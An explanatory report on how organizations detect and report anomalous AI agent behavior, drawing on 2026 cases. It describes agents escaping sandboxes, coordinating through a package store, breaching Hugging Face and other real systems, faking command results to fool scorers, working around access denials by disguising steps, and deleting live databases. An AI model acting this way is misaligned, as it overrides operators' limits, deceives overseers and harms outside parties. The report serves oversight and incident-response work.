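# Incident reporting for unexpected AI agent behavior inside organizations

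## What counts as anomalous agent behavior, and what a reporting system does

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps toward a goal. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, reconcile accounts and move files, often without a person approving each step. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for, such as deleting a live database or finding a way around a restriction. Incident reporting is how an organization learns of such events, works out what caused them and tries to prevent them from happening again. Airlines and hospitals have run reporting systems for decades, but the practice is new for agents and its terms are not yet settled.

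Anomalous behavior, the broadest useful term, is any agent behavior that departs from the agent's instructions, permissions or usual pattern, whatever the cause. The operator is the organization that runs the agent and sets its instructions and permissions.

### What an agent can reach

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, describes an agent as a model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model interprets the situation and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from other AI systems because they pursue goals rather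 than perform tasks. An agent's failure unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory lookups, rather than in a single exchange as a chatbot's can, so a description of the failure has to cover the sequence.

How much damage an agent can do depends on its access. An agent typically works through accounts and credentials, and can reach whatever they give access to, such as email, shared drives, customer records and payment systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's machine and changed the system until the computer no longer worked. Another agent, with access to a production server, reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

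### Why agent errors differ from software faults

Faulty software usually produces the same wrong output each time it gets the same input, so an engineer can reproduce the fault, find the code responsible and correct it. Agents fail much less consistently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times and, where the model allowed it, set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. They then scored the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while four successes in five score 0.36 and three in five score 0.04. Average consistency was low for every model and had improved little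 over the two years. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

A report may still be correct even if a colleague repeats the task and sees nothing wrong. The trace, which is the stored record of the agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results from the original run, is better evidence than a repeat run.

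Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants, whose output a person reviews, with unattended workflows, in which the agent's output is the final action and no one checks it first. Agents can also break explicit rules. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rule-following has improved more than consistency, and the newest models in their customer-service tests broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Testing before deployment can still miss the conditions behind an incident because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, agents assemble tools, data and sub-agents as they run, so those conditions may not have existed yet.

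A company may run thousands of agents on one model, and its competitors may use the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often such agents fail together. In one pair running on the same model, the first agent failed 39.4% of its missions and the second 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Part of the overlap presumably reflects missions that are hard for any agent, because agents from different vendors also failed together more often than chance would predict. But the association was stronger between agents that shared a model, and it appeared even when the agents never saw each other's output. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), when agents do exchange output, one may accept another's error as valid input, and agents built on the same model share blind spots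 that make them worse at catching it.

One odd event in one department may therefore be an early case of behavior that will occur wherever the model does similar work. This is the main argument for pooling, which means combining reports from several organizations to find shared patterns.

### Four causes that look alike

Suppose an agent in a manufacturer's accounts department emails a spreadsheet of suppliers' bank details to an address outside the company. A clerk finds the message in the sent folder the next morning.

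The agent may have made a plain mistake, picking the wrong address book entry when it had to send the file to the auditor. Mistakes of this kind come from a false belief about the facts. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a real case in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test environment and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

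An agent may also have the facts right but choose means that its operator would not have approved. For example, if the company's file-transfer system rejected the spreadsheet, the agent might send it through a private mailbox to finish the job. This is misalignment, in which an agent pursues aims or uses means that its operator did not intend, with no outsider directing it. Everyday cases are small and don't require a machine with long-term plans. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate used the episode to illustrate goal misalignment.

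An outsider may have steered the agent. One of the invoices it read that day contained hidden text telling it to forward the supplier list. Prompt injection is the placing of text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. It is one form of compromise, a category that also includes an outsider altering the agent or using stolen credentials. Ezell and colleagues describe how security testers extracted sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, using instructions in an email.

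A colleague who was authorized to use the agent may also have wanted the list and told the agent to send the file, perhaps with a job at a competitor in mind. In that case the agent followed its instructions, and the problem is misuse by a member of staff.

In all four versions the clerk sees the same email. Only the trace can distinguish them, by showing a wrong address lookup, a rejected transfer, a doctored invoice or a colleague's request. Even then, there may be more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. In a prompt injection, these include the malicious text and the developer's failure to filter incoming text. The manufacturer's decision to let the agent email strangers would be a cause in every version of the example.

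The cause also affects who should hear about the event. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that publicizing a little-known flaw can help attackers before anyone has fixed it. An accident involves no attacker. Because it may be unclear at first whether an event exposes an exploitable flaw, the article calls for a clear way to pass cases from safety handling to security handling.

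### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

For an organization watching its own agents, an incident is an event in which an agent crosses a limit or causes harm. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't. If the manufacturer's mail server had blocked the message to the unknown address, the clerk would have had a near miss to report.

Many official definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act require it, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The comparison doesn't settle whether one failure that recurs across many deployments of a model counts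 as one incident or many. The argument for recording near misses is that they reveal weaknesses before damage occurs, and Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that they can show "what nearly fails repeatedly."

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition made for agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) notes. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies call such systems "super intelligence", or SI, which is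 the US administration's term.

The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures, which may be explicit or implicit, must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. A control near-miss is an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not result in one. The agencies do not say how large an action must be to count as significant, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work.

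Hoefer applies the definition to a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. During a test, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A definition that requires harm might miss this case. The control definition appears to fit, because the model left the practice environment to which its task was limited. It fits whether the model mistook the real site for the practice one or knew the difference.

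The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. That target may be the AI itself, as when an attacker steals a model or poisons its data. One event can be both, as in the cases Pustozerova and colleagues refer to at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents gained unauthorized access to outside systems. But a control incident need not involve a break-in. The agencies' examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized movement of physical machinery.

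This division explains why the agencies leave out actions that result from prompt injection. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action, and the agencies count injected text as an instruction. In the doctored-invoice version, the agent was itself attacked, so investigators need to find out how the text got in, what flaw it exploited and who else is exposed. When nobody gave the instruction, they look instead at the model's behavior and the strength of the operator's limits. Counting the two kinds of incident together would also make it hard to tell how often agents cross limits unprompted. Misuse by a colleague seems to fall outside the definition too, since a person directed the action, although the agencies' only examples are prompt injection and a model with a deliberate backdoor.

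Five months earlier, NIST had divided incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, proposed one category for attacks on AI and another for "misuse or malfunction". The second category covered both a criminal's deliberate use of a model and a model's own errors.

Neither scheme helps the clerk much, because choosing a category requires knowing the cause. If a firm asked its staff to report only control incidents, they would have to diagnose each problem before reporting it. A wider term such as "anomalous behavior" works better for the initial report, and someone can assign a category after reading the trace.

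### The path of a report

In the supplier case, the clerk notices the message and reports what it contained, where it went and when. Someone then triages the report, assessing its urgency and likely cause and deciding who acts and how fast. A possible leak of bank details would probably mean suspending the agent and saving its trace at once. Investigators use the trace to establish which of the four causes applies, and the company makes a change, perhaps by restricting the agent to approved addresses. Someone then has to check that the change works, using repeated trials because an agent's behavior can vary between runs. Finally, the company shares what it learned with others who could meet the same problem, such as other departments, the model's developer or other firms.

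The word "report" causes some confusion here. In the agencies' guidance, "Report" is the last of five stages, after prepare, detect, respond and recover, and means telling affected parties, the government and the public. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise limits "incident reporting" to formal notice to an authority. The clerk's message comes earlier and is less formal, but the later notices may depend on it.

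Staff are one of four kinds of reporter. Monitors are another. A monitor is software, often a second AI model, that reads traces and flags suspect ones. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has both internal reporting channels for employees and a monitor that reads its coding agents' sessions. Monitors work at a scale that no staff could match, but they don't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. The analysis covered service incidents in general, so the figure shows gaps in automated coverage but doesn't measure how often monitors miss a misbehaving agent.

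Reports also come from outsiders such as suppliers and customers, who may feel the effect of an agent's action before anyone at the company knows of it. The three US agencies advise setting up channels to receive these reports. Finally, the agent itself may report. In the case Antipov describes, the agent told the developer that the database was gone and admitted it was to blame. Such admissions are fast and take little effort, but they are least dependable where they matter most, because an agent under an attacker's control may send no report or a false one.

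Anyone who sets up a reporting system for agents has to decide what people should report, how to triage the reports, and how to pool them with those of other firms. No one has yet compared complete designs, so the evidence comes from several partial sources. Company accounts of real incidents offer the most detail, though the company chooses what to publish. Monitoring records make it possible to count incidents, but only those involving behavior that the monitor can recognize. Public databases cover many firms, but Ezell and colleagues observe that they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning, which an investigator would most want. Aviation, medicine and software security have long experience of getting people to report and of sharing what they learn, but not with thousands of copies of one model. Researchers have also analyzed what a good system for agents would contain,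 but most of these analyses haven't been tested in practice. Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union can be tested more directly, by checking whether their wording would have covered the incidents of 2026.

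## What company accounts of real incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. For anyone designing a reporting system, the two months before the break-in matter more than the break-in itself. Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed something wrong in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but each time the agents carried on or soon resumed.

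The sequence comes from a technical report OpenAI published on August 26, 2026, and from OpenAI's shorter companion article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The warnings before the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, many of them without internet access. OpenAI gave the agents a shared login to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, so that they could install software. OpenAI did not intend agents on separate tasks to communicate.

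On May 8, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package store, but failed and left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 13, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own, using the package store as a message board. Their shared login already allowed them to write there, so they didn't need to hack it.

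The first human sighting that OpenAI describes came about two weeks later, around May 26, when agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as "instances of disallowed internet access." OpenAI does not explain in either account what the team concluded, whom it told or whether it stopped anything. The activity would probably already have counted as a control incident under the US agencies' later definition.

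The second warning came on June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which connections other machines on a network will accept. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen the same message board a month earlier.

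OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call advice. A plausible one is that responders expected a hacking test to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so once they had ruled out an intruder, the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation. They correctly identified OpenAI's own agents as the source, but they were wrong to treat that as reassuring.

Agent traffic kept growing until Artifactory crashed late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights. This time they took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they closed the routes they knew about, and on July 6 they reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. The tests resumed on July 7.

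This was a quick and competent response to a software vulnerability. But OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time, although its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the messages only as a side effect, and nobody had dealt with the agents' tendency to look for each other and for a way out. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight, Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon.

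### From the break-in to the disclosure

Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and kept expanding their access until July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Three minutes before the shutdown began, agents completed one of the test's challenges.

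Even then OpenAI had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. Responders made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence for days. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

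Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, compared the case with later ones. Citing early public reports, it wrote that OpenAI took roughly a week to recognize the agents' escape and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The dates OpenAI published in August show a longer gap of twelve days from the agents' return to the internet, or 55 days from the late-May sighting if that took place on May 26.

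### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's two accounts, released on the same day, differ in how critical they are of the early response. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the article says they "should have" and adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

The main organizational change is a misalignment protocol, which OpenAI is adding to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. OpenAI reasons that novel agent behavior may not fit the usual categories of "safety" or "security", and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. The protocol will specify which behaviors staff must escalate, such as unauthorized coordination between agents. It will cover what employees notice as well as what monitors flag, so staff would have a defined way to report an observation like the one in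 late May. It will also specify which teams respond and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the July 7 restart took place when those responsible for the response did not understand what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI also changed the default for the most severe alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27, in effect, someone had to make a case for stopping. Under the new rule, "we know which test this is" would not be enough to justify continuing, since the June alert was real. The rule helps only if an alert is classed as severe, and OpenAI is still developing its severity levels. Pausing when in doubt also means lost work, for which OpenAI offers no figures.

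OpenAI puts much of its confidence in monitors that read the agents' reasoning, but these monitors were not running on the tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but on June 27 a tool did raise an alert, people investigated it and the test went on, so a shortage of alerts does not explain what happened that day.

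### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 traces and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message, so a weekly review of odd behavior would have been far too slow.

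OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing the answers, while METR interprets the attack as having more to do with learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but their reasoning reflected a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they got them. In many traces, the agents also acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so anyone reading the traces as they accumulated would have seen this warning.

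METR also found that some agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another, which left false results in at least 96 traces, about 7%. The cases investigators found were all small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer, not at people. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is consistent with METR's finding only if OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded whatever the agents' tools returned, including false results. An organization that relies on traces to investigate its agents therefore needs some record that the agents cannot influence, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

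METR's investigation was tightly limited. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which had at first offered two. OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the traces dated from July 7 or later. The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reports that the text marks every redaction important to its conclusions. There was far too much material for the investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its investigators.

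METR and Redwood's work did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the events of May. It therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of why the warnings failed to stop them. OpenAI's own account is the only detailed source on why the warnings failed.

That account also grew over time. In an interim statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, OpenAI said that its agents had used four accounts on four other public services, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. In early August, its researchers revealed that agents had breached the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The late-May sighting and the June 27 decision became public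 at the end of August, as did the fact that agents had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on May 26. OpenAI has no evidence linking the repository incident to the July breach.

OpenAI's review of past activity covered millions of training and test runs. During one training run that helped produce the main model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply. Reviewers could detect these trends only by counting cases across many traces.

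### Anthropic's search of old records

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, an agent had broken into a real organization's systems.

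The agents were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

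Several of these traces contained explicit warnings. In all four runs of the first incident, the model eventually recognized in its reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. The model that published the package noted early in its reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The third model concluded that its target was real and stopped, as Anthropic wanted. But stopping didn't amount to a report, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular learned of the misconfiguration until the July review. An operator that wants agents to report has to give them a channel to a person and train them to use it.

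The two victim organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion either. The package index that hosted the malicious software removed it automatically, but this does not seem to have led anyone to trace the software back to Anthropic.

The first search also missed a case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agents the company had used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and those runs contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated filters passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and Anthropic found no further case of similar severity.

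Anthropic's description of the events also changed over six weeks. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. By September it was calling the actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. It had rerun one scenario with clearer signs that the setting was real, and the model still attacked. An organization that classified incidents by cause on the first day and never reopened them would have recorded these as faulty configuration.

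Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also checked recent internal tests and found several more misconfigurations that models had used. These were near misses that had not led to a compromise of outside systems, and they were discovered only because of the check.

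In another case, the report came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, and the institute published its findings on August 4. Anthropic's review had found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. The two rates are not comparable, because the institute gave every run internet access, while Anthropic counted all runs that could have had it, and the institute also counted a broader range of actions. But someone who saw only one figure would get a very different idea of how common the problem is from someone who saw only the other.

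### Visa forms and a false police tip

Smaller events took longer to surface. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes agents that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around fees and access restrictions, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The company considered these events much less serious than the break-ins, with minimal effect on the outside world. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

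The 20 visa applications belong to this group. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one was filed in May and 19 in August. Reporting systems exist to catch events like the May filing. It did no damage, it had an obvious cause (a practice site failed to load), and it could happen again whenever the same test ran. If someone had noticed it and fixed the test, the other 19 would probably not have followed.

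By August Anthropic was already searching its records, but it was looking for break-ins. On September 9 it reported that the wider search had found nothing of similar severity. The visa forms don't contradict that report, because Anthropic ranks them as far less severe. A search for the worst cases will tend to miss minor ones that repeat.

On July 18, a different model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). The tip went to spam, and Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) confirms that it never reached detectives. Anthropic notified the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. The spam filter prevented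 harm, but it also kept detectives from questioning the tip and tracing it to its source.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

### A company that only uses agents

OpenAI and Anthropic build models, keep large archives of traces and employ people to study them. Most firms that run agents do none of this. PocketOS, which serves rental businesses, is more typical. In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Ticong (2026) reports what the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine development work when it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to delete the company's live database and backups.

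The deletion took nine seconds, so no report made after it began could have stopped it. A useful report would have had to flag an earlier, less dramatic sign, such as an ordinary file containing a token that could delete live data, or an agent picking up a credential that nobody had given it. It is unknown whether anyone at PocketOS had seen such a sign.

The company also did not have to search for the incident, because its customers felt the effects. The same is true of the deleted databases at Replit and in the case on SecurityLab. Firms that use agents tend to hear about failures that break something. An error like that of Anthropic's agent, which quietly sent a form to the wrong website, could go unnoticed at such a firm indefinitely.

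### Failures that recur

The delays have a pattern.

| Case | When it happened | When the operator recognized it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| Three break-ins during security tests (Anthropic) | April onward | July 24 | July 27 |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By September 9 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October |
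| False homicide tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 |

Where the dates of recognition and notification are both public, the company told those affected within three days of recognizing what had happened. Recognizing it took between nine days and about seven months. A rule requiring companies to notify quickly once they know of an incident would have changed little in these cases, since most of the delay came before they knew.

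Many of these episodes began with a task that the agent could not complete as set. The first notes at OpenAI came from agents with missing files. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In two of Anthropic's break-ins, the agent could not reach its simulated target, and the visa forms came after a practice page would not load. Ordinary staff can recognize a broken or impossible task without any knowledge of AI, and it gives them a reason to check what the agent did next.

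Information also failed to reach the people who could use it. At OpenAI, one group saw the message board in May and another identified it in June, yet the leaders handling the July outage did not realize it existed. Each group had evidence that looked tolerable by itself: an odd note, some test traffic, a crashed server. Even a simple shared log of anomalous behavior, searchable by system or by test, might have helped people connect these observations.

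Finally, the first repair tended to close the route the agent had taken. After OpenAI patched Artifactory, its agents found another way through within about a day. Closing the route is necessary and sometimes enough, as it may be with a mislabeled test page. But when an agent has been looking for a way around a limit, investigators also have to ask what it will try next and whether other agents on the same model are already trying it.

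### Hindsight, selection and self-interest

The staff on call in May and June did not know what would happen in July, so the events of those months were harder for them to recognize as warnings than they are in hindsight. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees in training is simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website. It has not said how many other oddities its teams noticed that spring, or how many of them led to no incident. Without those numbers, no one can work out how often stopping on every such signal would have halted useful work for no benefit.

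Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in. The main model had been trained while the message board was in use, and its agents rebuilt one from scratch after the original was gone. Action in late May, before much of that training, might have achieved more, but this is a guess that OpenAI's account can't confirm or rule out.

The cases are also an unusual sample, because most come from two companies that build models, and the worst occurred in hacking tests run with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. Agents in an accounts department are therefore unlikely to behave like those in ExploitGym. The PocketOS incident shows that the risk in ordinary use is real, but one founder's post is not enough to estimate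 its size.

A more important gap for the design of a reporting system is that none of these accounts describes an employee who reported something odd, got a prompt response and so prevented an incident. Such cases may be common, but they leave companies with little to publish and no victim to notify. Company accounts can therefore show how reporting fails, but they give almost no measure of how much it helps when it works.

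Everyone who wrote these accounts also has something to protect. Anthropic's July article lists ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage. Crane was writing about products that other companies had sold him. Even METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The most credible passages are those that go against the writer's own interests, such as OpenAI's description of the June 27 decision or Anthropic's admission that its first search missed a break-in. A company's estimate of how well its new safeguards would have performed deserves more caution until someone outside the company has tested it.

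## What automated monitoring catches that staff do not, and the reverse

Monitoring records can include problems caught early that company accounts leave out, because a monitor logs its alerts whether or not the behavior did any damage. OpenAI released an unusually full set of monitoring figures in March 2026, less than four months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The figures cover the company's own coding agents and include a comparison with employee reports.

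### OpenAI's monitor and its first five months

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads the whole trace of an agent's session after it ends. The monitor looks for actions that conflict with what the user wanted or with internal security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes, it assigns a category and a severity level and passes suspicious cases to people. That is fast for a review but too late to stop something like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. OpenAI says a shorter delay could eventually let it check actions before agents take them.

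OpenAI's monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety oversight and security response teams. Many came from staff deliberately provoking bad behavior as a test. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which is reserved for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (roughly, the sustained pursuit of a hidden goal).

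In one case OpenAI described, an agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. An employee who checked only the finished work would probably have had nothing to report. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged the behavior, and rewording them made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

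OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of this traffic escapes the monitor, mainly in custom or local setups. That could still be thousands of sessions, and those setups may well produce a disproportionate share of unexpected behavior. A bigger limitation is that the figure covers only standard internal coding work. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in ran without monitors of this kind, so monitoring nearly all the coding traffic gave no protection against the agents in those tests.

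### What agreement with staff reports proves

OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and found further cases that people might have missed. Those further cases are good evidence that a monitor adds to staff reports, but the fact that it flagged everything employees reported is weaker evidence than it looks.

Ecologists have long used the overlap between two searches to estimate how many animals they failed to find, and the same method works for incidents. Let *n*₁ be the number of real cases that staff report, *n*₂ the number that the monitor flags, *m* the number that both find, and *N* the unknown total. If the staff reports are a fair sample of all cases, the monitor should catch about the same share of them (*m*/*n*₁) as it catches of the total (*n*₂/*N*). Setting the two shares equal gives

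*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose staff report 10 cases, the monitor flags 200, and eight cases are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 200 / 8 = 250. The two sources together found 202, so about 48 cases are on neither list. If all 10 staff cases are on the monitor's list, as at OpenAI, the estimate falls to the 200 that the monitor flagged, and the monitor would seem to have missed nothing.

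This holds only if the two sources find cases independently, meaning that the cases staff notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. But staff tend to notice conspicuous behavior, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. For example, an organization might have 1,000 cases, 100 conspicuous and 900 quiet. The monitor catches all the conspicuous cases and half the quiet ones, 550 in total. Staff report 10 of the conspicuous cases and none of the quiet ones. Because the monitor also caught all 10 of those, the formula gives a total of 550 and misses the other 450 cases. The staff reports can't be used to detect this error, because none of them concerned a quiet case.

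The formula will instead overstate the total if staff mostly report problems that leave little sign in a trace, because the overlap will be small. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so someone has to remove them from the monitor's list first.

A small number of employee reports would also leave the monitor's miss rate uncertain. Tarre gives no count of the reports, but suppose there were 10 and they were a fair sample. If the monitor misses a share *q* of all cases, it has a (1 − *q*)¹⁰ chance of catching all 10. That chance is still 5% when *q* is 26%, so catching all 10 cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate as high as 26%. A hundred reports, all caught, would lower the limit to about 3%, though only for the kinds of behavior that staff report.

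OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses something in open-ended real work.

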